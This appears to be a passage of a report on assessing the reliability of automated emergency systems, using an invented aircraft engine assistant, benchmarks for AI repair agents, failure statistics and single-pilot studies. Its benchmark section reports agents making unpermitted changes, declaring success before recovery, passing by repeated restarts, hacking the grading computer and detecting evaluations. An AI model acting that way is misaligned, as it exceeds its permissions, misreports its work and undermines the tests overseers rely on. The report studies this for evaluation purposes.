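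Other work suggests that guided testing helps. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) reports that a guided method found failures at a higher rate than random testing in three simulated environments, with a budget of 150,000 test cases. But a method can reach a high rate by finding the same weakness many times, so assessors should also count distinct kinds of failure.

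### When the search finds nothing

When a search finds no failure, a different algorithm, simulator or list of disturbances might still find one. Sitorus and colleagues compared three search algorithms on the same 100 situations, and each missed collisions that another found. In one situation, the avoiding ship was much faster than the other two ships, and only the algorithm that favoured sharp turns caused a collision. That algorithm found the fewest collisions overall, an average of 52 over five training runs, compared with 67 and 65 for the others. An assessor who used only the best algorithm would have recorded that situation as safe.

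In two other situations, none of the algorithms managed to cause a collision because the other ships were too slow, too far away or on routes that couldn't meet the ship's own. These results aren't evidence that the avoidance system works, since it never faced a serious threat. Assessors should therefore check how close each unsuccessful attempt came to causing a failure.

Guided searches depend on near misses to choose what to test next, and some failures have none. Suppose the engine assistant fails only after one exact sequence of six events, with ten possibilities for each event. There are a million such sequences, so 100,000 random runs would have only about a 10% chance of including the one that causes the failure. If the assistant behaves perfectly until the sixth event, a guided search has no near misses to follow and may do no better than random testing.

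Developers can measure how many flaws a search misses by planting some in a copy of the system without telling the people who run the search. If the search finds only six of ten planted flaws, finding none in the real system is weak evidence that the system has no flaws. Finding all ten would be more reassuring, though the real flaws may be of kinds that nobody thought to plant.

### What the simulator leaves out

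A search can find only failures that the simulator can produce. The table lists some ways an invented simulator for the engine assistant could mislead its developers.

| Omission | What happens in the simulator | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor faults | A failed sensor gives no reading, whereas a real one may drift to a plausible value | Heat real sensors until they fail, and replay their readings |
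| Physical effects | Every shutdown takes 15 seconds | Time real valves when hot, cold and vibrating |
| Computer delays | Messages arrive instantly | Connect the assistant's real computer to the simulated engine |
| Human behaviour | The pilot always responds after five seconds | Use the range of times from trials with surprised pilots |

Sitorus and colleagues modelled wind, current, engine power and rudder forces in their ship simulator, but they describe no radar or other sensor for detecting traffic. The avoidance system apparently received the exact positions and speeds of the other ships. A real system might lose track of one ship behind another, which could cause failures that this search could not have found.

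Testers should check a simulator against reality by writing down its predictions before the real run, along with how large an error they will accept. They should then give the simulated and real systems the same inputs and compare the timing of each step as well as the final result, because a simulator can get the outcome right for the wrong reason and may then get the next case wrong. If testers adjust the simulator to match some real runs, they need different runs to check it.

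Averages can conceal the errors that matter most. Suppose the simulator allows 15 seconds for a shutdown, and 20 real shutdowns take 15.2 seconds on average. That looks like excellent agreement, but two of the 20, with very cold valves, took 22 seconds. In the faster of the two invented engine failures, the pilot had 10 seconds to object. With a cold valve, only 3 remain:

30 − 5 − 22 = 3 seconds.

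Repeating simulated failures on real equipment helps testers identify those that exist only in the simulator. Testers also need to repeat narrow passes and a random sample of the cases that the simulator rates as safe, because otherwise they won't find failures that the simulator missed. If 30 randomly chosen "safe" cases all pass on the real equipment, up to about 10% of such cases could still fail, at 95% confidence.

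Some flight tests are too dangerous to carry out, and cost limits the others. Engineers may have to test an engine on a stand instead of on a wing. According to a paper published by the International Test and Evaluation Association (ITEA, 2026), programme managers prefer proven technology because their budgets receive great scrutiny. The paper proposes cheaper flight experiments to develop an autonomous safety system to the point where these managers could consider it.

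### Scenarios written by a model

Developers can also train a model to generate test scenarios. This produces large numbers quickly, but the scenarios may omit the same situations that the system under test is unprepared for. Suppose the developers train both the engine assistant and the scenario generator on the same 50 overheating events, none of which involved a burst air duct. The generator produces 100,000 variations, and the assistant handles 99.9% of them. This is weaker evidence than success in 100,000 separate emergencies, because the tests are all variations on the same 50 events and may not include a burst duct. The same problem can arise if one language model both controls the system and writes its tests.

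One way to check the test set is to withhold some real incidents from both models. If ten are withheld and the generator can't produce anything resembling four of them, the test set lacks kinds of emergency that have already happened. Scenarios from mechanics, accident reports and the hazard analysis can fill some of the gaps.

Field records are another independent source. *An Adaptive Testing Approach Based on Field Data* (2025) tested a system that monitors patients through body sensors. The method simulated patients using a clinical database and adjusted the tests in response to the system's outputs. It found several previously unknown failures, and improved most on a non-adaptive version when it focused on patients in critical condition. Field records help keep simulated patients from all behaving alike, but they contain few examples of the rarest emergencies.

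Scenarios can also fit one version of a system too closely. When Sitorus and colleagues changed the avoidance system to turn left instead of right, their trained search caused collisions in 19 of the 100 situations, down from 68. A developer who reused the old search might report that collisions had fallen by nearly three quarters. After more training on both versions, the search caused collisions in 55 situations, so most of the apparent improvement came from an outdated test. Developers should retrain the search after every significant change to the system.

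### AI agents that repair computer services

Online services are easier to test realistically because testers can break a working copy of the actual software. Several groups have done this to evaluate language-model agents, which read a failing service's records, diagnose the fault and issue commands to fix it. Because a learned component chooses the action in these tests, the results are more relevant to learned emergency systems than most of the evidence from aviation. However, the tests cover only software, where a tester can restore a wrecked service in minutes.

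Two of the best-known benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, run services on Kubernetes, software that starts, connects and restarts the parts of an online service. They then inject a fault, which the agent must diagnose or repair. Clark and colleagues write that both mostly inject one fault into an otherwise healthy system, usually in the application itself. Six of ITBench's 36 service-repair scenarios use a tool that creates symptoms, such as stopped programs or lost messages. In both benchmarks, the fault injectors run where an agent could find them and switch them off.

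AIOpsLab and ITBench don't seem to score the harm an agent does. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) reports that AIOpsLab accepts a repair if every service is running afterwards, and that ITBench accepts one if the alert clears. By those tests, an agent could delete a queue of customer orders to relieve an overloaded service and still pass. Clark and colleagues report that an agent could pass 8 of 18 ITBench repair problems just by restarting programs repeatedly, without fixing the defect. Both reports come from the makers of rival benchmarks, who have a reason to stress the weaknesses of earlier ones.

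SREGym includes 34 problems from AIOpsLab and ITBench and 13 that use new kinds of failure, such as disk errors and interacting faults. The table shows how often three agents both diagnosed and repaired the problem when the testers added no unrelated disturbances.

| Agent and model | Problems from AIOpsLab and ITBench | New kinds of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 18% |
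| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61% | 28% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 58% | 15% |

Success on familiar faults was therefore a poor guide to success on unfamiliar ones. The scores in the right-hand column are imprecise because they come from only 13 new problems, with three attempts at each. Claude Code's score there rose to 49% when the testers added distracting faults, probably at least partly by luck. Agents repaired 22% to 62% of the failures they had diagnosed wrongly, depending on the agent and the conditions. Some recognised a familiar symptom and applied a standard fix, while others kept trying until something worked. Repeated attempts may be acceptable for a website, but an engine assistant can't try shutting down each engine in turn.

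Some benchmarks don't let the agent act. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) replays recorded observations from 754 failures, and the agent has to identify the cause. This makes runs easy to repeat and compare, but it can't test whether an agent would do damage, because the agent can't change anything. Fu and colleagues also cite a 2026 diagnosis-only version of ITBench, on which leading models scored below 50%.

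Incident-Arena gives the most recent results and does check for harm. It has 20 repair tasks, each with a one-hour limit. To pass, the agent must restore the service while traffic continues, and the repair must survive a restart or a repeat of the original trigger. The agent must also leave protected data intact and change only what the task permits. Across 3,000 trials of ten models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the best configuration passed 64.3% of the time.

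Of the 1,948 failed trials, 448 (about 15% of all trials) included a change that the task did not permit. In 261 of those, the agent changed a part of the system unrelated to the fault. In 1,638 trials the agent carried out every step of the reference repair, but 41% of these trials still failed. About half of these failures occurred because the agent declared success before the service had recovered, and most of the rest because it broke a safety condition, often by changing a setting it had already corrected. Giving eight models more time to reason raised their pass rate only slightly, from 39% at the lowest of five effort levels to 44% at the highest.

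These scores leave out two things an assessor would need. Every Incident-Arena task contains a real fault, so the benchmark can't measure how often an agent would intervene needlessly on a healthy service. For an emergency system, that rate may matter more than the repair rate. The benchmark also records only a pass or a failure, so a harmless change outside the permitted list counts the same as lost customer data. An assessor should add trials with no fault and give each harmful action a severity class.

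Agents can also undermine the test. In an earlier version of one task, an agent exploited a flaw to run its own commands on the computer that graded it. Fu and colleagues cite research in which models could often tell an evaluation from real use, so they removed obvious signs of testing from the agents' instructions. A fixed-rule engine cut-out can't recognise a test and change its behaviour, so older safety tests didn't need this precaution, but tests of language-model agents do.

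### Tests with operators present

The final tests include the people who will work with the system. Stanford University (2026) describes flights, conducted with a US test pilot school, that measured how an AI assistant affected pilots' workload, decisions and ability to diagnose confusing failures. According to Aeronautics Magazine's *Air Force Tests AI Copilot to Reduce Pilot Workload*, 24 military test pilots used the assistant on an iPad in a Learjet 25. It gave advice but did not control the aircraft. The flights can show what pilots ask an assistant and when they trust it, although test pilots are not typical users.

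When a system under test can act, someone must be ready to stop it. Counting how often that person steps in doesn't distinguish silencing a warning from preventing a crash. The Pilot Intervention Rating Scale separates such cases. Robert Joslin, a former FAA test pilot who now teaches at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, proposed it in Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025). "Intervention" here means the pilot's action rather than the system's. The examples in the table are invented.

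| Score | What the pilot avoided | Procedure | Example with the engine assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inconvenience | Existing | The pilot silences a repeated warning as the manual describes |
| 2 | Inconvenience | Improvised | The manual's method fails, and the pilot turns down the speaker |
| 3 | Minor damage or injury | Existing | The pilot uses the override when the assistant reduces thrust needlessly in cruise |
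| 4 | Minor damage or injury | Improvised | The override does not respond, and the pilot holds the throttle in place |
| 5 | Major damage, serious injury or death | Existing | The pilot uses the override to stop a needless shutdown just after take-off |
| 6 | Major damage, serious injury or death | Improvised | The override fails after take-off, and the pilot cuts the assistant's power |

A rater reaches the score by answering a few yes-or-no questions and can't give half marks. If the pilot had to step in during take-off, departure, approach or landing, the score is at least 5, however small the action, because there is little room for error near the ground. The same rule covers possible collisions. The difference between odd and even scores is useful to developers because an even score means the existing procedures did not cover what happened.

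Joslin tried the scale on voluntary safety reports that pilots had sent to NASA, and described the results in a talk, *Pilot Intervention Rating Scale for Identifying and Categorizing Pilot Contributions* (2026). A keyword search produced 139 reports, and he read them and kept the relevant ones. He gave a 5 to a case in which the pilot had to step in to avoid missing the runway, although the instruments showed the aircraft on course. He gave a 1 to a case in which the pilot had to correct a speed of 270 knots where the US limit was 250. The reports date from the 1980s to 2024, nobody had verified them, and none was about AI. The exercise shows that the scale can sort written accounts, but not that several testers in a cockpit would give the same event the same score.

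Even if raters agree, the scale doesn't record cases where a pilot should have stepped in and didn't. The scores are also ranks, not amounts of harm, so averaging them would be a mistake. Five flights that score 1 and one that scores 6 are much more worrying than six flights that score 2, although the averages are almost equal. A pilot may also step in needlessly, so Defense Acquisition Magazine advises checking whether each action preserved or reduced safety margins.

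That check requires knowing what would have happened if the pilot had waited, which a simulator can help show. Suppose pilots stop the engine assistant on 12 of 200 test flights. The testers can replay those 12 flights from the recorded data without the pilot's action. If the assistant would have corrected itself in seven cases, its warnings probably need to explain its actions better. The other five are failures of the assistant, and the developers should add them to the scenarios for the next round of fault injection.

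## Estimating the failure rate from few emergencies

Fault injection and guided searches show how the engine assistant can fail. To compare the assistant with a severity limit, the assessor also needs to know how often it fails, but real emergencies are too rare for the assessor to measure this rate directly.

### Failures per hour and failures on demand

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) recommends using a failure rate for systems that actively control a dangerous process, and the probability of failure on demand for systems that act only when needed, such as a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system.

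Measuring missed interventions per flight hour would make the engine assistant look more reliable than it is. If engines overheat once in 100,000 flight hours, a trial of 10,000 hours would probably include no overheating, so even an assistant that could never close the fuel valve would show no missed interventions. Needless interventions should still be measured per flight hour, because they can happen on any flight.

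The probability of failure on demand depends on which demands occur. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, defines it using the operational profile, which gives the probability of each demand in actual use. Suppose that 90% of overheating engines fail slowly and the assistant misses 1 in 10,000 of them, while 10% fail quickly and it misses 1 in 100:

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00109, or about 1 in 900.

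If only 1% of the test cases were fast failures, the same assistant would appear to fail on about 1 demand in 5,000. Learned components can be just as sensitive to the mix of test cases. Zhao cites an evaluation in which the language model GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another, so its estimated reliability changed substantially with the assumed mix.

### What a run without failures shows

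Developers can bound the probability of failure on demand in the same way as they bound pilots' success rate in a trial. To show with 95% confidence that it is below 1 in 1,000, they need enough independent demands, n, that an assistant exactly that bad would have at most a 5% chance of handling them all:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.999) = 2,994.2.

They therefore need 2,995 demands without a failure. Dividing 3 by the target approximates the number needed, which is about 300 demands for 1 in 100 and 30,000 for 1 in 10,000. If the assistant fails once, the number needed for 1 in 1,000 rises to about 4,740. The fleet of 1,000 aircraft in the earlier examples flies three million hours a year and would meet only 30 demands in that time, so collecting 2,995 would take a century.

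One success in a real emergency is weak evidence of reliability. Daleo reports that Autoland's one recorded activation ended safely, but a system that worked only 5% of the time would have a 5% chance of the same record. At 95% confidence, one success therefore supports a lower bound of only 5% on the success rate. An assessor who initially treated every success rate as equally likely would estimate the chance of success next time as (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2) after n successes and no failures, which is two-thirds after one success. Nearly all the evidence that Autoland is reliable has to come from outside its service record, although neither figure suggests that it is unreliable.

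According to Zhao, the calculation for 2,995 demands also requires independent demands drawn from the real operational profile, a fixed version of the system that resets between demands, and an accurate way of judging failures. These conditions are easy to break without noticing. For example, if the program that checks the results misses a fifth of the failures, 2,995 apparent successes show only that the assistant fails on fewer than about 1 demand in 800.

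Dependence between tests can do more damage. Suppose the developers make 3,000 tests by varying each of 50 recorded emergencies 60 times, and the results within each group have a correlation of 0.1. The tests then carry roughly as much information as

3,000 ÷ (1 + 59 × 0.1) = 435 independent ones,

which supports a claim of only about 1 in 145. If every test succeeds, the results can't reveal how strong the correlation is, so the assessor has to judge it from how the developers made the tests. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) considers independence reasonable when demands are rare and the software and its surroundings effectively reset between them. That fits real engine failures better than 60 variations of the same one.

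### Importance sampling

Importance sampling needs far fewer simulator runs. Testers create dangerous conditions more often than they occur in service, then correct for having done so. Kruse and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals*, tested a version of it on an aircraft system that avoids collisions with the ground. The correction is a weight for each run:

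weight = true probability of the conditions ÷ probability with which the testers sampled them.

If testers simulate a burst duct 1,000 times as often as it really occurs, each failure in a run with a burst duct gets a weight of 1/1,000. The estimated failure probability is the sum of the weights of the failed runs, divided by the total number of runs.

Suppose that an error in a temperature reading follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the assistant fails whenever the error exceeds 4. The probability of that is about 3 in 100,000. With ordinary sampling, the relative error of the estimate is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of failures, so a 10% error requires 100 failures:

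100 ÷ 0.0000317 = about 3.2 million runs.

If the testers instead draw the errors from a bell curve centred on 4, about half the runs end in failure. A run with an error of x has a weight of e^(8 − 4x), which is 0.000335 when x is 4 and 0.000006 when x is 5. Because the weights vary so much, the testers need more than 100 failures to get the same 10% error in the estimated failure rate, which takes about 450 runs.

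That error covers only chance variation between runs. If the real standard deviation is 1.2, the assistant fails about 43 times in 100,000, more than 13 times the estimated rate. More runs would shrink the error without correcting the estimate. A rare condition that nobody modelled can also make the estimate too low. Suppose that on one flight in 1,000 a damaged sensor raises the standard deviation to 3. The assistant would then fail about four times as often as estimated, but the overall standard deviation would rise only from 1 to 1.004, a change that would be hard to detect in ordinary flight records.

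Testers can check how much the estimated failure rate depends on the assumed distribution of errors by recalculating the weights under several plausible distributions, without repeating the runs. If the estimate rises from 3 to 43 in 100,000, the assessor should use the higher figure until someone measures the real errors better. The original runs may cover a very different distribution too poorly for this check, and testers would then need new runs.

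Testers can also sample in the wrong place. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) warns that importance sampling can fail when the sampled conditions do not cover the ones that matter. If the assistant also fails whenever the error is below −4, sampling around 4 will practically never produce such a case. The estimate will then be half the true value, but its margin of error will still be small. Searching for failures beforehand can help testers find the separate regions they need to sample. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with guarantees for a limited number of runs, but these guarantees address chance error in sampling and can't correct a wrong assumption about the real world.

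### Why testing alone is not enough

In the early 1990s, two pairs of researchers argued that testing could not demonstrate the extremely low failure rates that regulators wanted from software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for an average of about 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of about 114 years.

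Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by asking what an observer with no prior knowledge could infer from a period without failures. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the observer has an even chance of seeing another 1,000. The observer must see a billion hours without a failure before having an even chance of seeing a billion more.

Fixing each fault as it appears tends to improve reliability less and less, because testing tends to reveal the most frequent faults first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the estimated average time between failures rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while total testing time grew almost twelvefold. A fix can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one.

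Butler and Finelli noted an exception that matters for emergency systems. If a system receives an input only once a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls from over a million years to 16 days. They warned that slower systems usually take longer to test, and that someone must check each answer.

The engine assistant partly fits this exception. If a missed intervention is catastrophic, the limit of one per billion flight hours allows the assistant to fail on 1 demand in 10,000. Showing that takes about 30,000 simulated demands, or three weeks of testing at one minute each. The exception doesn't cover needless interventions, because the assistant runs throughout every flight. To show by testing alone that catastrophic needless interventions happen less than once in a billion hours, the developers would need about three billion flight hours without one,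 which would take the fleet of 1,000 aircraft 1,000 years.

Faster computers have made it practical to run large numbers of simulated demands. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini accepted this but said the main doubt is then whether the test equipment and the checks on its results can be trusted. They also rejected the common claim that they had set a fixed limit of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 for any software. What developers can show depends on the system, since a reactor protection system may need only a few lines of code while air traffic control needs a vast network.

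The 1993 article reports that British nuclear guidance did set such a limit: assessors could not assume that safety-critical software failed on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands. Requirements for whole protection systems have nevertheless become stricter, from 1 failure in 10 million demands for the Sizewell B reactor to 1 in a billion for the newer, proposed UK EPR. Engineers can hope to approach such figures only by combining separate protections, which can still fail together from a common cause.

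### What prior evidence can add

Tests are rarely the only evidence. An assessor may also know that a design is simple, that engineers have proved parts of it correct, or that similar systems have worked well. Bayesian inference combines this prior evidence with the test results.

In an invented case, the assessor is 90% sure that the assistant fails on only 1 demand in 10,000, but sees a 10% chance of a flaw that makes it fail on 1 in 100. The assistant then handles 500 demands without a failure. A sound assistant would do so 95% of the time and a flawed one only 0.66% of the time, so the probability of a flaw becomes

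(0.1 × 0.0066) ÷ (0.1 × 0.0066 + 0.9 × 0.951) = 0.0008.

After 500 demands instead of 30,000, the assessor is more than 99.9% sure that the assistant is sound. But if the flaw caused a failure on only 1 demand in 2,000, a flawed assistant would pass all 500 tests 78% of the time, and the probability of a flaw would drop only from 10% to 8.3%. The tests rule out the flaw quickly only if it causes frequent failures.

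Littlewood and Strigini had already considered this Bayesian approach in 1993. In their example, an assessor can test a system for only 1,000 hours but wants to show that it has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure. To reach that conclusion, the assessor must essentially believe it before testing starts. The Bayesian reply is therefore correct, but its conclusion depends mostly on the prior evidence.

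Conservative Bayesian inference limits the risk of overstating the evidence. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, then calculates the worst result consistent with them. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show how many more failure-free demands this can require. Suppose an assessor wants a 99% chance that a system will handle its next 46 demands. If the assessor starts by treating every failure probability as equally likely, 4,602 demands without a failure are enough. If the assessor specifies only how much probability that starting belief places in each of three ranges of failure probability, the number rises to between about 39,000 and 47,000.

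A single failure raises the less cautious figure from 4,602 demands to 9,229. Developers may propose to fix the fault and restart the count, but this is often more lenient. If the failure came on the 1,000th demand, a fresh count would end after 5,602 demands in total instead of 9,229. Following earlier research, Salako and Muhammad keep the whole record and assume that the fix has not changed the system's reliability.

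Starting confidence matters even more when test results may be correlated. Salako and Zhao (2022) report in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* that, in this case, an assessor who begins with too little confidence can eventually lose more of it as successes accumulate, presumably because a system with long streaks of success and failure would also produce a long run of successes.

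Prior evidence is most useful when a system might have no dangerous faults at all. An engineer may be able to check every case of a short written rule and argue convincingly that it has none, although a single dangerous failure would disprove this. This is much harder for a learned detector. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) suggests drawing prior confidence from simpler safety subsystems, such as one that brings a driverless car to a safe stop, because these may not need machine learning. In the engine assistant, a written rule that blocks a shutdown unless the other engine is delivering thrust could provide similar confidence.

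### What service records leave out

Service records come from real emergencies, so they avoid most doubts about the simulator. But a list of activations can't include emergencies in which the assistant did nothing. Suppose the assistant's log shows 40 responses to overheating engines, 38 of them successful, for a success rate of 95%. If mechanics' inspections reveal 50 overheating events in the same period, the real rate is 38 out of 50, or 76%. Assessors need to count emergencies using a source other than the assistant. They also need reports of brief activations that a pilot cancelled, but these reports may never reach the manufacturer if the flight ended normally.

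A change in use can make an accurate record misleading. In the example at the start of this section, 10% of the overheating engines failed quickly, and the assistant missed about 1 demand in 900. If an airline moves the aircraft to routes where 30% of overheating engines fail quickly, the same software will miss about 1 in 330.

Assessors can still use some of the old evidence when conditions change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate how much it counts when a driverless car moves from winter to summer driving. In their illustration, difficult scenarios make up 14% of the total in winter and 9% in summer, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. Under these conditions, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure can replace about 120 summer ones. If the car has already completed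 200 summer scenarios, the 1,000 winter ones raise the assessor's confidence from 84% to about 90%, and further winter driving would add little. The calculation assumes that the car doesn't change.

Software updates can invalidate earlier service data. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) explains that two major standards, IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems and ISO 26262 for cars, let developers rely on a service record only if it is long and comes from identical software on an identical processor. IEC 61508, for example, requires a year or more. Retraining a learned component would therefore end its record. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) points out that a repair after a serious failure may also make the earlier data obsolete.

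Combining the records of both versions can hide a bad update. Suppose the old version of the engine assistant handled 5,000 demands without a failure, and the new one fails on 5 of its first 100. Together, that is 5 failures in 5,100 demands, or about 1 in 1,000, although the new version is failing on 1 in 20. The problem will take longer to show up in the combined figure if the old record is longer. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) makes the same objection to simple Bayesian updating, and recommends asking experts how much the change has probably affected reliability.

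Engineers can sometimes show that an update to a written rule affects only the colour of a warning and leaves the shutdown logic alone. Retraining, however, can change a model's response to any input, so developers should at least replay every recorded emergency, and a large sample of ordinary flights, through the old and new versions and examine each difference. If the two versions agree on all 40 logged emergencies, they could still disagree on up to about 7% of future ones, at 95% confidence.

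### What to log at each activation

An assessor can separate versions, uses and causes only if the aircraft recorded them at the time. For the engine assistant, each activation record should contain at least the following:

| What to log | How the assessor can use it |
|---|---|
| Versions of the software, model and settings, and the sensors fitted | To keep evidence from different versions apart |
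| Readings from both engines, from several minutes before the warning until landing | To decide whether there was a demand, and to replay the event on later versions |
| Flight phase, weather and equipment that had already failed | To compare real demands with the test cases |
| Times of every alert, pilot action and valve movement | To find late interventions and failed vetoes |
| The learned component's score and the threshold for acting | To check whether its scores match the share of real emergencies |
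| Inspection findings, and who classified the event under which definition | To separate justified shutdowns from needless ones, and correct mistakes later |
| Aircraft, fuel batch, maintenance base and any related events | To find activations that share a cause |

The airline should also record the flight hours under each version, which are needed to calculate the rate of needless interventions. It should save the same readings when an engine comes close to the limit but the assistant doesn't act, and when a pilot or mechanic finds overheating that the assistant missed. The recorder needs its own power supply and sensor connections, since a fault that stops the assistant could otherwise erase the evidence.

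## Comparing the system with the crew it replaces or assists

Whether an airline should use the engine assistant depends on what would happen without it, as well as on how often it fails. In this invented comparison, an average lone pilot with the assistant has 30 accidents per 10,000 overheating engines.

| Alternative | Accidents per 10,000 overheating engines | Is a lone pilot with the assistant safer? |
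|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts | 1,000 | Yes |
| Average lone pilot | 60 | Yes |
| Careful and competent lone pilot | 25 | No |
| Two-pilot crew | 15 | No |
| Two-pilot crew with the assistant | 8 | No |

The risk ratio is 0.03 if nobody would otherwise act and 2 if the alternative is a two-pilot crew, although the assistant performs identically in both comparisons.

The right comparison usually depends on the decision being made. An airline that already flies with one pilot should compare the assistant with that pilot working alone, while an airline that wants to remove its second pilot should compare it with the two-pilot crew. The "careful and competent" pilot is a standard for how good a system ought to be, and Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a similar one for driverless cars. Such a standard prevents developers from claiming success because their system outperforms drunk or exhausted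 drivers.

The last row is easy to forget. A company that compares one pilot using new automation with two pilots using old automation has left out the case of two pilots using the new automation.

### One pilot at the controls

Aircraft makers have asked EASA to consider letting one pilot fly a large airliner during the cruise while the other rests. The concept, called extended minimum-crew operations, is meant to reduce the number of pilots on long-haul flights. EASA commissioned a study from the Dutch and German aerospace research centres, whose conclusions are not the agency's.

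In *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) compared having one pilot at the controls with the present two-pilot crew in about 25 situations, from a planned rest break to an engine failure. They drew on published research, interviews with industry, simulator experiments and a survey of European pilots. The survey, described in *Report on pilot incapacitation management* (Rutten, Roelen and colleagues, 2024), produced 6,300 usable responses. Airlines and pilots' unions distributed it, so pilots who were worried about flying alone may have been more likely to reply.

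The experiments were much smaller. According to EASA's *Second Stakeholder Engagement Workshop Minutes of the Meeting* (2024), the researchers planned about ten crews per task and did not expect statistically meaningful results. Even if all ten crews handle an event correctly, the true failure rate could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The researchers also decided not to simulate incapacitation because an actor would have had to play the pilot.

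**Incapacitation.** A second pilot notices when the first is unwell. In a 1971 experiment with simulated subtle incapacitation, colleagues took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to notice, and 90 seconds on average. Rutten and colleagues want a monitoring system to do as well, but found no equipment that could. They also considered having a flight attendant check on the pilot every 15 minutes. If the incapacitation began at a random moment, the next check would come 7.5 minutes later on average, five times the 90-second average in the experiment. Cargo flights may have no attendants.

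Complete incapacitation is rare, but the project's reports disagree about how rare. Citing the same 2004 study, the incapacitation report gives a rate of up to 0.45 per million flight hours, while Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, give 0.45 per 10 million. This matters for the design. If the aircraft must not be lost this way more than once in a billion hours of flying alone, the automation can fail to save it after 1 incapacitation in 450 at the higher rate:

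0.45 per million ÷ 450 = 1 per billion.

At the lower rate, it can fail after 1 in 45.

Pilots in the survey noticed subtle or partial incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours, more than 4,000 times the higher rate for medical incapacitation. This figure probably includes severe fatigue, and it leaves out cases that nobody noticed. A system that detected only a collapsed pilot would therefore miss most of the incapacitation that colleagues notice.

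The companion report on single-pilot flying also cites US accident data from the 1980s. On scheduled airline flights, the other pilot recovered the aircraft after all 51 recorded incapacitations. On charter and similar flights, 32 incapacitations led to 32 deaths, all in single-pilot operations. This is good evidence for the value of a second pilot, but weaker evidence about the new concept, in which the aircraft would have much better automation and a second pilot on board. Accident data may also omit lone pilots who recovered in time to land.

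People can be groggy and slow after waking. Published research suggests that this sleep inertia lasts up to 35 minutes, although according to the workshop minutes, none of the reviewed studies tested pilots. In the simulator, crews dealt with an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut short a rest period. But the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began, so the experiment did not test a pilot woken by the emergency.

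Most participants in another experiment found it hard to follow a rule that kept the woken pilot from working for a fixed time, especially if that pilot was the captain, so an assessor should not assume that crews would obey it in an emergency. Some emergencies would also leave no time to wait. After a rapid loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, people typically have 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness, in which a sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand the problem and put on a mask.

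In the sleep experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue while only one pilot was at the controls, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. The researchers scheduled the sessions for early morning so that participants would be tired enough to sleep, so the 80% figure is not an estimate for flights in general. Workload was comfortable or lower, and the pilots at the controls reported boredom.

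A complex system failure could raise the workload sharply, though the effect varied considerably between crews. Pilots who expected a passenger's medical problem to get worse and called their colleague back early had less to do than those who waited. One pilot made a mistake in choosing a diversion airport, which the crew corrected only after the other pilot returned.

Rutten and colleagues point out that when an engine fails, the pilot must work out which one has failed, with nobody to check the answer. They consider some other form of cross-check necessary for equivalent safety. The engine assistant could provide one by comparing the pilot's choice with its own sensor readings. But if the assistant chooses the engine, it can't also be the independent check on that choice.

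Rutten and colleagues conclude that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated" for flying with one pilot at the controls. They did not show that it is more dangerous. Manufacturers had withheld details of their new systems, so the researchers could not judge how much those systems would help. The study is a strong reason not to approve the concept on the evidence available in 2025, but it is weaker evidence of how safe a finished design would be.

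The gap would look smaller if the comparison were with a crew in which one pilot is napping. EASA's guidance already allows one pilot to nap for up to 45 minutes, then take 20 minutes to recover, while the other flies. The concept in the simulator experiments lasted 150 minutes, more than twice as long, but the awake pilot faces many of the same problems in both cases.

### The manufacturers' case and the pilots' objections

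TNW's *Automation plans for planes are ‘dangerous gamble,’ EU pilots warn* (2024) reports that Airbus expects its automation plans to reduce crew fatigue and increase efficiency. Airbus was developing the plans for its A350 and testing several tools, including one that can automatically shut down an engine in a fire. It promised to prove that the tools improve safety before introducing them. The companion report lists the plans' design aims, which include managing drowsiness, reducing workload, helping with system failures and allowing safe lavatory breaks.

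The fatigue argument has some merit because pilots would have more opportunities to rest, but Rutten and colleagues could not tell whether pilots would end up less tired. The researchers also expect no economic benefit unless regulators extend pilots' permitted duty hours, and they found no sign of such plans. If regulators did extend those hours, longer shifts could offset some of the benefit of the extra rest.

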